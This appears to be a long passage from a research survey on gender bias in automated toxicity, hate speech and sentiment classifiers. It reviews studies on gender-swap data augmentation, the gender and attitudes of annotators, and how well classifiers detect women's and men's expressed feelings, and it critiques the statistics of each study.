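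Park and colleagues tested augmentation, which they call gender swap, on the sexist tweets. Their test set was 576 pairs of template sentences, such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)", filled with offensive or harmless words. Because both genders get the same sentences, the equality difference here is the gap between the error rates for women and men.

Before any correction, the gaps ranged from 13 to 37 points, depending on the type of network and how it represented words. Every classifier was more likely to label a sentence abusive if it contained female words, so they wrongly flagged more harmless sentences about women and missed more abusive sentences about men. Park and colleagues also trained the same networks on a second dataset, 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, and the gaps never exceeded five points. They attribute the difference to the second dataset being larger,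 more balanced and more systematically collected. This fits the view that skewed data causes the gap, but the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

They tried two other remedies alongside gender swap. One was to start from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from a large body of text, after debiasing them to remove gender stereotypes. The other was to train the network on the 60,000 tweets first and then on the sexist ones. The results below are for a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a text one word at a time and is now largely of historical interest.

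| Remedy | AUC on original test | AUC on templates | False negative equality difference | False positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Debiased embeddings and gender swap | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Training on the larger dataset first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
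| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in the gaps. Combined with debiased embeddings, it produced the study's best result, reducing the gaps by 98% and 89% with a small loss of accuracy on the original test. But the same combination in a convolutional network left gaps of 16 and 10 points.

Even in the best case, the AUC on the template sentences was 0.667, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give. The classifier's error rates had become almost equal for women and men, but they were still high. Using all three remedies made it much more accurate on the templates but left somewhat larger gaps.

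Some of these errors may come from the test itself. The classifier was trained to detect sexism in tweets, but the templates label any insult as abusive, including "You are a stupid man", which is rude but not sexist. The classifier is arguably right not to flag that sentence. This mismatch would also explain why the template AUC rose so much when the network was first trained on tweets labelled for abuse in general.

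### When the label should change

A swap can change the correct label of a training text, just as it can in a test sentence, but the third step of augmentation always keeps the original label, so the classifier learns from some wrong labels. For example, if the tweet "Get back in the kitchen, woman" is labelled sexist, its copy "Get back in the kitchen, man" is labelled sexist too. Most people wouldn't call the copy sexist, because there is no stereotype that men belong in the kitchen, and the sentence could easily be one friend hurrying another along with dinner.

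Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied training data built on the opposite assumption. Crowdworkers had made small edits to sexist tweets so that they were no longer sexist, and one way to do this was to change the gendered words. The edited tweets went into the training set with the label "not sexist". (The name of this method, counterfactually augmented data, is confusingly close to counterfactual data augmentation.)

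After training on the edited tweets, BERT, an early transformer, caught more sexism in posts containing gendered words. Its false negative rate on these posts fell from 0.64 to 0.33, but its false positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.37, so it wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless posts. Sen and colleagues suggest that training on such edits makes a classifier rely more on the gendered words and less on their context. Changing the label after a swap can therefore strengthen the association that rebalancing should remove, while keeping the label can teach the classifier wrong answers.

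In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Davani, Omrani and colleagues try to separate the two cases automatically. They object to always equalising predictions because hate speech often draws on stereotypes about a particular group. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each version of a sentence is and requires equal treatment only where the versions are about equally likely. This is a sensible compromise, although a sentence's likelihood doesn't determine whether it is hateful.

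Swapping words from a list also doesn't generalise to words outside the list, as Tokpo and Calders (2023) note in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*. Words with several meanings are another problem. In Bangla, *dada* can mean "brother" or "grandfather", so Joy, Mahy and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias Mitigation for Bangla Classification Tasks*, made a separate copy of the text for each possible counterpart: "sister", "sister-in-law" and "grandmother". Their list had 573 word pairs, and human checkers still had to correct 548 wrong swaps caused by such words.

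### Augmentation tested on real text

Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, tested augmentation with BERT on real posts instead of templates. Their datasets do not record which gender a post mentions, so they wrote a program to infer it. The program splits a post into sentences and searches each one for grammatical patterns that contain a gendered word, starting with the subject. It assigns a sentence about "the pioneering female CEO" who faced criticism from "some men in the industry" to women, because the CEO is the subject. A post with several sentences gets the gender assigned to most of them.

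The program does not recognise names, and it is less reliable on online comments than on biographies, where it was right more than 99% of the time. In the Civil Comments data, according to the annotators, 94% of the comments it assigned to women were about women, but only 72% of those it assigned to men were about men. Mistakes like these make the two groups look more alike, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

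Sobhani and Delany distrust templates because classifiers do badly on them. On a set of sexist, racist and neutral tweets that overlaps with Park's, BERT's average accuracy across the two classes was 82.7% for real tweets and 68.6% for template sentences. On a second set, it was 93.0% and 73.0%. Sobhani and Delany conclude that the templates do not reflect the content of the datasets. That is probably true, but getting simple sentences wrong is also a weakness in a classifier, and testing it on real tweets from the same collection as its training data may not reveal that weakness.

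They compared two forms of augmentation. The standard form copies every training text, including those with no gendered words to swap, and so doubles the training set. Their own version copies only the texts in which the program has found a gender. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means BERT was right more often for posts about women.

| Dataset | Posts | No augmentation | All texts copied | Only gendered texts copied |
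|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist tweets (17,000) | Offensive | 9.3 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| | Harmless | −8.6 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Offensive tweets (24,000) | Offensive | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| | Harmless | −8.3 | −7.5 | −5.3 |
| Posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites (35,000) | Offensive | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| | Harmless | −10.9 | −6.8 | −3.2 |

On all three datasets, BERT trained without augmentation caught a larger share of the offensive posts about women than of those about men, and also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless posts about women. Park and colleagues found gaps in the same direction with older networks. Augmentation cut some of the gaps by more than half and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. None of the gaps disappeared, and the two-point gap for offensive tweets in the second dataset did not shrink.

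Some of these numbers depend on very few posts. Judging by the shares that Sobhani and Delany publish, each test split of the second dataset contains only about 40 harmless tweets about women, so a gap of eight points amounts to three or four tweets. Each split of the first dataset has about 100 offensive tweets about men. Averaging over three splits helps a little, but the differences between the two forms of augmentation could easily be due to chance. The fall from 10.9 to 3.2 points in the third dataset is the most reliable result because it is based on several hundred posts for each gender.

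The same shares raise a problem for the idea that skewed data causes the gap. In the third dataset, about 69% of the posts about women are offensive, compared with 59% of the posts about men. In the second, the figures are 92% and 79%. But in the first, about half of the tweets about either gender are offensive. If the gap came only from a difference in these shares, the first dataset should have had almost no gap, but it had the largest one for offensive posts and a sizeable one for harmless posts.

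Skewed data could still explain the gap. Individual words can be skewed even when the totals are not. For example, "women" might appear mostly in sexist tweets while "she" appears mostly in harmless ones. The program's mistakes about men could also hide a real difference. Nobody can tell from the totals whether either is the case. Augmentation reduced the gap here, but that does not prove that skew caused it, because swapped copies push a classifier to treat women and men alike wherever the difference came from.

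Sobhani and Delany also measured the gap in sentiment analysis, using more than two million tweets. It was below one percentage point for both positive and negative tweets, so rebalancing had very little to correct.

### Gender-neutral sentences and Bangla

The earlier study by Sobhani and colleagues added gender-neutral test sentences. Neutral words were scarce in the training data, so the team rewrote 60% of the suitable texts to include them. They replaced the originals instead of adding copies, because adding copies would have worked as a remedy for the gap.

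The BPSN AUC is low when harmless sentences about a group score too high. On the sexist and racist tweets, it was 0.58 for women, 0.79 for men and 0.81 for neutral sentences. On a large set of general abusive tweets, from the same source as Park and colleagues' second dataset, it was 0.98 or 0.99 for all three. The classifier seems to have learned something particular about female words rather than reacting to gendered words in general. This agrees with Park's findings but is hardly independent evidence, since both studies used templates and much the same tweets.

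Joy and colleagues tested four existing Bangla classifiers by swapping the gendered words and names in thousands of texts and counting how often the classifier's answer changed. It changed for 7.5% of texts in toxicity detection, 5.2% in hate speech detection, 4.5% in sentiment analysis and 0.5% in sarcasm detection. These figures show how much gendered words and names affect the classifiers' answers, but not which gender the classifiers disadvantage.

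They then retrained the classifiers, with and without swapped copies, and tested them on the texts for which the answer had changed:

| Task | Answers that still changed after retraining on the original texts | Answers that still changed after retraining with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Hate speech | 46.3% | 6.9% |
| Sentiment | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Sarcasm | 11.1% | 8.9% |

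Ordinary retraining, without rebalancing, removed most of the changes in three of the four tasks. But the test used only texts that the old classifier had handled inconsistently. Many of these were probably borderline cases, so almost any new classifier would do better on them. The test also could not detect new changes in texts that the old classifier had handled consistently. The comparison between the two columns is more informative, and it shows that swapped copies helped a lot with hate speech and a little with sarcasm.

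### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use augmentation with newer models. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that training transformers on Dutch texts with swapped identity terms improved detection, group fairness and average counterfactual fairness. That average covers many kinds of identity, so it does not show how much the gap between women and men changed.

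Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, use augmentation as the baseline for a new method. They distinguish a two-sided form, which trains on the originals and the copies, from a one-sided form, which trains on the copies alone. A related method, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the words in randomly chosen texts without adding copies, so the dataset stays the same size.

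They argue that simple swaps produce text unlike real text, and that training on it makes a language model worse at language in general. They therefore have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and discard the rewrites that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. The method reduced stereotyping in five models, from BERT to a small version of Llama 3, without the usual loss of fluency. The main tests measured whether the models favored stereotyped sentences, and none involved toxicity detection.

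For prompted language models, the problem may have reversed. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detection. They used 421 templates, each with versions about women and six other groups, such as Muslims and immigrants. All four models were at least 95% accurate on HateCheck as a whole, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. But two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you," for example. Differences in false positives largely disappeared when the researchers compared the same sentences across groups.

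Park's networks wrongly flagged harmless sentences about women, while these models missed hateful ones. The two results are not strictly comparable, because HateCheck has no sentences about men as a group and the comparison is with other targets of hate speech. The newer pattern is not unique to language models. Wang and Song cite a 2021 study in which BERT classifiers trained on labelled examples misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. Training data could explain both kinds of error. A classifier trained on a collection built by searching for sexist terms would learn to treat "woman" as a sign of abuse, and one trained on few examples of hatred against women would fail to recognise it.

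Rebalancing is harder to apply to prompted models, because they don't learn the task from a set of labelled examples that the user could rebalance. Users can change the instructions instead. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to their instructions, but the gap for women remained.

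## The view that the gap comes from whose judgements count as correct

Rebalancing changes which texts a classifier learns from, but it assumes the labels are correct. Some researchers think the labels are the real problem. Toxicity can't be measured objectively. Jigsaw defines it by whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, and that differs from person to person. A label records what some annotators thought, so a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly also reproduces those annotators' standards. For emotions, the writer's own label can be used to check those of outside readers, who can misread men's descriptions of their feelings. Toxicity labels can't be checked this way, because the writer of an insult isn't an authority on whether it is insulting.

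Suppose three women and seven men label the comment "Calm down, woman, the adults are talking." All the women find it toxic and none of the men do, so the majority label is "not toxic". Rebalancing would keep that label, and counterfactual data augmentation would add a "Calm down, man" copy with the same label. As with skewed texts, an accuracy test would not expose the problem, because the test labels come from the same pool of annotators.

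The three-to-seven split is realistic. Excell and Al Moubayed (2021) found in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* that women supplied only 34% of the labels in a widely used set of more than 160,000 Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people. If annotators were assigned at random at that rate, women would outnumber men on only about 8% of the comments.

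If this explanation is right, women and men should label the same comments differently, and a classifier trained on women's labels should reproduce women's judgements better than men's.

### Classifiers trained on women's and on men's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested both predictions on 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". Of the workers, 28.6% were women, 55.6% were men, and the rest gave another answer or none. The analysis included only ratings by women and men, and only for comments that both had rated.

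Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was .468 for women and .494 for men. Women's scores were also lower on average, but the difference was tiny, at 0.043. In the published data, "very toxic" is −2 and "very healthy" is 2, so a lower score means a more toxic comment. Binns and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that women found the comments less toxic, but they probably read the scale the wrong way round. Excell and Al Moubayed found almost the same difference, 0.048, in data from the same project, and also found that women labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic.

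Binns and colleagues built ten training sets from women's ratings, ten from men's and ten from a balanced mix, and trained a classifier on each. To label each comment, they drew ten of the relevant group's ratings at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They labelled the test comments in the same way. All 30 classifiers were simple models that add up a weight for each word or pair of adjacent words.

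The classifiers trained on men's labels caught 42% of the comments that women considered toxic and 46% of those that men did. The classifiers trained on women's labels caught 43% and 47%, respectively. This gap of four percentage points disadvantages women, but it was the same whichever group supplied the training labels. The classifiers trained on mixed labels caught a larger share of the toxic comments in every test set.

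The lower true positive rate that Binns and colleagues report for women's labels means more false negatives. They describe the result as more false positives for women, but they also report similar true negative rates for women's and men's labels, which implies similar false positive rates.

The sampling method may explain part of the gap. A typical comment had about three ratings from women and six from men. Drawing ten ratings from three women still captures only three opinions, and an average of three opinions varies more by chance than an average of six. The women's labels would therefore be harder to predict even if women and men judged comments the same way.

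Excell and Al Moubayed apparently used individual annotators' labels instead of averages, which avoids this problem. They trained BERT on women's labels or men's labels, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and found a similar pattern:

| Study | Labels used for training | Caught, of comments women labelled toxic | Caught, of comments men labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Men's | 42% | 46% |
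| | Women's | 43% | 47% |
| Excell and Al Moubayed | Men's | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| | Women's | 79.9% | 85.3% |

In both studies, classifiers trained on women's labels were slightly better at catching the comments that men considered toxic than classifiers trained on men's own labels. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a classifier works best for whichever group labelled its data. A more likely explanation is that women label more mild comments as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would then catch milder comments, and a test based on their labels would be harder. The comments that women labelled toxic did contain slightly fewer offensive words, by an average of 0.1 per comment. But Excell and Al Moubayed report only true positive rates for these classifiers, so it isn't clear whether the ones trained on women's labels also flagged more harmless comments.

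They suspected that swear words caused the gap. They had trained another BERT model to predict, from a toxic comment, whether a woman or a man had labelled it. Women and men had each supplied half of the labels, yet the model predicted "man" 67.7% of the time, and more often when the comment contained many offensive words. They take this as a sign that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on men's opinions. This is weak evidence, because women and men gave very similar labels. The text therefore reveals little about who the annotator was, and a model trained on it could lean towards either gender.

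One recommendation is to delete offensive words from the training data. This made the guesses more even but hardly changed the gap in toxicity detection, which fell from 6.9 to 6.4 points for classifiers trained on men's labels and rose from 5.5 to 5.8 points for those trained on women's.

### Gender or attitude?

Gender may be a poor guide to annotators' standards. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked American annotators about their beliefs as well as their gender, race and politics. In their first study, 641 people rated 15 posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

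Women rated the racist posts as more offensive than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. The annotators' own racist beliefs, measured by a standard questionnaire, accounted for about 26% of the variation in these ratings, while gender, converted to the same measure, accounted for about 2.5%. Women's and men's ratings of the other ten posts did not differ significantly. The second study was closer to ordinary dataset construction, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Gender had no significant effect on the ratings of any kind of post, while racist beliefs still affected ratings of the racist ones.

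This comparison favours attitudes, since both the posts and the questionnaire were about race. Gender would most plausibly matter for posts about women. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) studied such posts in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They recruited 19 women and 24 men in the United Kingdom to judge whether 1,600 posts from two existing collections were sexist or misogynistic. Each post received up to 23 labels. The annotators also answered questions about authoritarianism, acceptance of hierarchies between social groups, and hostility to feminist demands.

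Men's odds of labelling a post as sexist were about three times those of women with the same attitude scores. If women had the stricter standard, one would expect the opposite. But after correction for multiple tests, the gender difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.073). The effects of attitude were significant (p = 0.039 for each). Annotators high in authoritarianism labelled more posts as sexist, and those high in the other two attitudes labelled fewer.

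With only 43 annotators, we can't conclude from the difference between 0.073 and 0.039 that attitude matters and gender doesn't. Oddly, the annotators with the highest authoritarianism scores showed no significant effect. Agreement between annotators was also barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02), so many of the labels may be noise. Attitude clearly predicts labels better than gender for racist posts, but the evidence is too weak to say whether it does for sexist posts.

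Gender also correlates with attitudes. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women scored higher on empathy and lower on support for offensive speech, with correlations of 0.26 and −0.20. If gender affects a dataset's labels mainly through attitudes like these, recruiting more women as annotators will change the labels only slightly.

The same team checked whether Perspective's scores were closer to women's or men's ratings in the second study. For posts in African American English, the scores correlated more strongly with women's ratings, by 0.10 for offensiveness and 0.22 for racism. For posts with slurs and other vulgar words for groups of people, the correlation with offensiveness ratings was 0.10 higher for men. The racist posts showed no significant difference. These are a few results out of dozens of comparisons, in what Sap and colleagues call a pilot study, but they suggest that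 a classifier can match women's ratings better on some kinds of text and men's on others.

### Recruiting different annotators

The most direct remedy is to recruit equal numbers of women and men. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) describes how researchers tried this by choosing 42 of 129 volunteers at a Brazilian university to make the group as balanced as possible. The group was more balanced by sex than by ethnicity or sexual orientation.

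However, only three people labelled each tweet. If each annotator is either a woman or a man, one gender always outnumbers the other on a given tweet, and random assignment from an evenly split pool would give a quarter of the tweets three annotators of the same gender. Researchers who want balance for each text have to assign annotators by gender, or average women's and men's labels separately and weight the two averages equally.

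Giving women's and men's judgements equal weight would raise the overall share of toxic labels in the Wikipedia data by less than 0.3 percentage points. Women labelled only 1.72% more comments as toxic than men did, and raising women's weight from 34% to 50% would move the overall share by about a sixth of that difference. The labels of individual borderline comments could still change.

A more targeted approach is to recruit annotators from the group that a comment is about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tried this with 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments archive. Each comment got five ratings from African American annotators, five from LGBTQ annotators and five from a control group who were neither. The study did not compare women with men.

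The average differences were small. The odds that the control group would rate a comment as toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ group and did not differ significantly from those of the African American group. But disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On about 12% of the comments, the control group's mean rating differed from that of the African American group by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure was almost the same for the LGBTQ group. About 71% of these comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly. Some of these disagreements must be due to chance, since any two groups of five people will sometimes differ by a point. A second control group would have shown how often that happens.

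Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT model on each group's labels:

| Labels used for training | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ annotators | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American annotators | 0.709 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels was the best on one test and the worst on the other. Neither test can show whose labels are better, because each takes its own annotators' judgements as correct. Goyal and colleagues make this point, and it applies equally to women's and men's labels. Choosing whose labels to test against is a decision about moderation policy that accuracy figures can't settle.

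### Keeping the disagreement

Other remedies avoid choosing a single standard. One, which Jigsaw used, is to train the classifier to predict the share of annotators who find a comment toxic instead of the majority's answer. "Calm down, woman" would then get a score of 0.3, which shows that some people objected. But it would get the same score if one woman and two men had objected, so the share does not show whether women and men disagreed.

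Another option is to predict each group's judgement separately. A website could then see, for example, that a comment is likely to offend 70% of women and 35% of men. The classifier can be a single network with a separate output for each group or even each annotator, or it can take a description of the annotator as input along with the text. Both methods need individual labels and annotators' details, which are scarce. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets that average about four and six annotators per text. With so few, the "women's view" of a comment may be the opinion of two or three people, so the classifier has to find patterns across many comments.

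The main objection to these methods is that gender explains little of the disagreement. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 to predict individual annotators' labels in five tasks, including offensiveness and sentiment. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number. The personal details improved its predictions slightly, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the personal details to the ID number gave no substantial further improvement.

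The personal details were almost useless for annotators who were not in the training data. The details had helped mainly with people whose combination of them was unique in the dataset, where they worked like an ID number. The model had learned how particular people label, but very little about how women or men label in general. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test gender alone, but gender is unlikely to help much by itself if all four details together don't.

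Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, reached a similar result with three offensiveness datasets. No single characteristic, including gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. In two of the datasets, the maximums were 1.7% and 2.6%. Two annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

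Even a very small effect can decide a label, though. Suppose 52% of women and 48% of men find a comment toxic. Gender then explains less than 0.2% of the variation in their answers, so it barely helps predict one person's opinion. Yet by majority vote, a large enough panel of women would label the comment toxic, while a large enough panel of men would label it harmless. This can happen only with borderline comments. If 90% of women and 86% of men object, both panels give the same label.

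Wang and colleagues state the general principle. They divide each person's label into three parts:

label = average for the text + shift for the person's group + individual deviation

Averaging the labels of n people from the same group divides the variance of their individual deviations by n but leaves the group's shift unchanged. A difference between groups can therefore be clear in their average labels even when it cannot be seen in individual labels.

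They tested this by prompting nine language models to predict annotators' labels, with and without a description of the annotator. The description hardly improved predictions for individuals, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.587 to 0.589 at most. But when they averaged the predictions for each text, the mean squared error against the true share of annotators who objected fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of this improvement may have little to do with demographics. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its predicted share is close to 0% or 100%. Adding different descriptions varies the answers, which makes the average less extreme. Random descriptions might have a similar effect, and testing them would show how much of the improvement is due to demographics.

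*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) reports that annotators' demographic information helps hate speech detection only under certain conditions, including plenty of training data, annotators who mostly agree on the training texts, and test texts that divide people. The paper's classifier relies mainly on the text and uses the annotator's demographic details when the text leaves it uncertain. The improvement was concentrated in the texts that people disagreed about most, where the panel example suggests gender could matter.

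### Language models as annotators

Researchers now also use language models in place of human annotators. This makes it harder to tell whose judgements count as correct, because a model prompted with a text alone usually returns one label, and there is no list of annotators to check.

The models that Wang and colleagues tested also underestimated disagreement. Without descriptions of the annotators, they predicted that 37.1% of the texts would offend fewer than one person in ten, but only 16.8% did. With descriptions, they predicted this for about 26%, which is still far too many. A model that makes this error could easily label a comment harmless when a sizeable minority, perhaps mostly women, finds it offensive.

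Telling a model who the annotator is does not reliably help it predict individual labels either. Jiang and colleagues trained several models on their sexism labels, with and without a short description of each annotator's background and attitudes. Adding the description raised the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, from 63.8 to 65.8 for FLAN-T5 but lowered it from 50.3 to 43.4 for Llama 3.

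Direct comparisons with women's and men's labels are difficult because the datasets are small. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses one set of 299 posts, with labels from 336 men and 711 "non-men", a category that includes women and everyone else who does not identify as a man. A difference between the two groups is therefore not strictly a gap between women and men.

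Prompting a model to answer as a woman may also lead it to rely on stereotypes. Wang and colleagues told their models never to infer an opinion from an identity, and gave "as a woman, she would..." as an example to avoid. But the same prompt asked whether the annotator's group would find the post more or less offensive than other people would, which seems to require inferring opinions from identity.

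## The view that women and men put feelings into words differently

Choosing different annotators won't help if a text contains too little evidence of the writer's feeling for anyone to recognise it. Suppose two people each tag their own post "lonely". One writes, "I feel so alone tonight." The other writes, "Made pasta, watched the match." Almost any reader or program would recognise loneliness in the first post, but almost none would in the second.

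More training examples wouldn't solve this. If "watched the match" is as common in contented posts as in lonely ones, a classifier can't use the phrase to detect loneliness. If men write more posts like this than women do, classifiers will miss more of men's feelings, even when men wrote half of the training texts and every label is correct.

This view would explain author gaps, and the evidence comes from emotion recognition, not toxicity detection. If it is right, the gap should appear with word lists, which don't learn from labelled texts, as well as with trained classifiers. Human readers should also make more mistakes on men's texts than on women's, and a classifier trained only on men's texts should still do better on women's.

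### Hotel and restaurant reviews

TripAdvisor reviewers rate what they review, so each text comes with a kind of label from its own writer. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, ran a word-list program on reviews by people in the UK. The program was less accurate on men's reviews than on women's for restaurants and for every type of hotel tested. Thelwall concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit, and found no evidence that separate word lists for women and men would help.

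*Sentiment analysis software has female gender bias, research reveals* (University of Wolverhampton, 2018) reports that women used more words like "lovely", "delicious" and "amazing", while men used more words like "location", "building" and "beer". A sentiment word list includes "lovely" but probably not "building". However, men may mention beer more often just because they are more interested in it, which would be a difference in topic rather than in how they express an opinion.

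A word list might also happen to fit women's vocabulary better than men's. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, therefore tested classifiers that learned their own vocabulary from reviews. Each training set had the same number of reviews at each of the five ratings, so the gap could not come from one gender giving more extreme ratings. The classifiers were support vector machines, a standard method before transformers, and they learned from single words and sequences of two or three words.

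Thelwall trained the classifiers on women's reviews, men's reviews or an equal mix, and measured how closely their predictions correlated with the reviewers' ratings. With 4,000 training reviews of three-star hotels, the correlations were 0.775 to 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.745 to 0.76 for men's. Even the classifier trained only on men's reviews predicted ratings better for women's reviews. The pattern was the same for four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, at almost every training set size.

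Training on reviews by the same gender helped slightly when the number of reviews was fixed. Women-only training worked best for women's reviews in 10 of 14 comparisons, and men-only training worked best for men's reviews in 7 of 14. But adding reviews by the other gender always helped more. For example, a classifier trained on 1,000 men's reviews was always less accurate than one trained on 2,000 reviews by both genders.

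This is good evidence that skewed training data is not the whole explanation, at least for reviews. If classifiers did worse on men's texts only because they had seen too few of them, training only on men's texts should have reversed the gap.

The gap is small, though. Correlations of 0.78 and 0.76 mean that the predictions account for about 61% of the variation in women's ratings and 58% of the variation in men's. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, which meant discarding about 70% of the reviews and misclassifying up to 10% of the rest, so the true gap may be slightly larger. He balanced the reviews by rating but not by length, and a longer review gives a classifier more text to use. Ratings also reflect judgements of a hotel rather than feelings, so a man who liked everything except the price might write a glowing review and give the hotel three stars.

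### TalkLife posts labelled by their authors

The TalkLife study avoids two of these problems because users of the platform state their own gender and tag each post with their mood. Smirnov and colleagues pre-registered the study by publishing their hypotheses and statistical thresholds in advance. They hypothesized that classifiers might make more errors either on women's posts, because women are often underrepresented in training data, or on men's, because men express their feelings less.

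They started with 6.6 million posts from August 2011 to January 2019. They kept only posts with one of the 16 chosen mood tags and a female or male author, then removed very short and very long ones, which left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people. They ran nine standard tools on these posts: three word lists, including VADER, and six trained classifiers. They also ran nine open language models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, on their own computers to protect users' privacy.

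The tools use different labels, so Smirnov and colleagues converted every answer to positive, negative or neutral. An answer was wrong only if it was neutral or had the wrong sign. They separated the two kinds of mistake:

valence error = wrong sign / (wrong sign + right sign)

salience error = neutral / (neutral + right sign)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts tagged "sad" as follows: 60 negative, 15 positive and 25 neutral. The valence error leaves out the neutral labels, so it is 15 out of 75, or 20%. The salience error leaves out the positive labels, so it is 25 out of 85, or about 29%. The total error is 40%. The two rates don't add up to the total because they have different denominators.

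The denominators also make the valence error harder to interpret. If 10 of the 60 correct answers became neutral, the valence error would rise to 15 out of 65, or 23%, even though the classifier would not have given any more posts the wrong sign. A higher valence error for men could therefore be partly due to classifiers labeling more of their posts neutral. Two of the nine tools, LEIA and SiEBERT, never label a post neutral, so this problem does not affect them.

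The results for the nine standard tools were remarkably consistent:

| Posts grouped by | Comparisons | Valence error significantly higher for men | Valence error significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative mood | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion (five) | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Mood tag (16) | 144 | 115 | 0 |

The gap was larger for salience errors, as expected if men's posts contain fewer signs of feeling. All nine language models also had higher error rates for men on both measures. The gap appears within single mood tags, so differences in which moods women and men tag can't fully explain it.

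The 207 comparisons all use the same posts, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The significance tests also treat each post as independent, although the average person wrote about 12. A few prolific users with an unusual style could influence many comparisons at once. With so many posts, even a very small gap can be statistically significant, so these counts are evidence of the gap's direction but not of its size.

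### Human readers make more mistakes about men too

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the problem might start with human annotators who misjudge men's feelings more often than women's.

They tested this with enISEAR, a set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019). People in the UK and Ireland had written the descriptions by completing sentences such as "I felt shame when..." for seven emotions. Men wrote 423 of them and women wrote 578. Five new people then read each description with the emotion word removed and guessed what the writer had felt. The emotion was often difficult to guess. For example, one person had felt shame "when my daughter was rude to my wife", which could just as well describe anger.

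The readers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. With the majority guess as the answer, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%. The p-value was 0.001 for the individual guesses, but five guesses about the same description are not independent. The majority comparison avoids that problem, and its p-value was 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The mix of emotions doesn't explain the gap, even though some emotions are much harder to guess than others. Troiano and colleagues' counts imply that readers were wrong about 53% of the time for shame and less than 1% for joy. But if readers had been equally good with both genders, the mix would have produced an error rate of 24.9% for men and 25.7% for women, a small gap in the opposite direction.

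The German version of the dataset fits the theory less well. Men wrote 78% of its descriptions, compared with 42% of the English ones, so German readers should have made more mistakes, but their error rate was slightly lower (about 24% compared with 25%). The German descriptions were also only about half as long, so a short text can contain enough information. The comparison is rough because the languages and readers differ, but it suggests that the English result may not hold everywhere.

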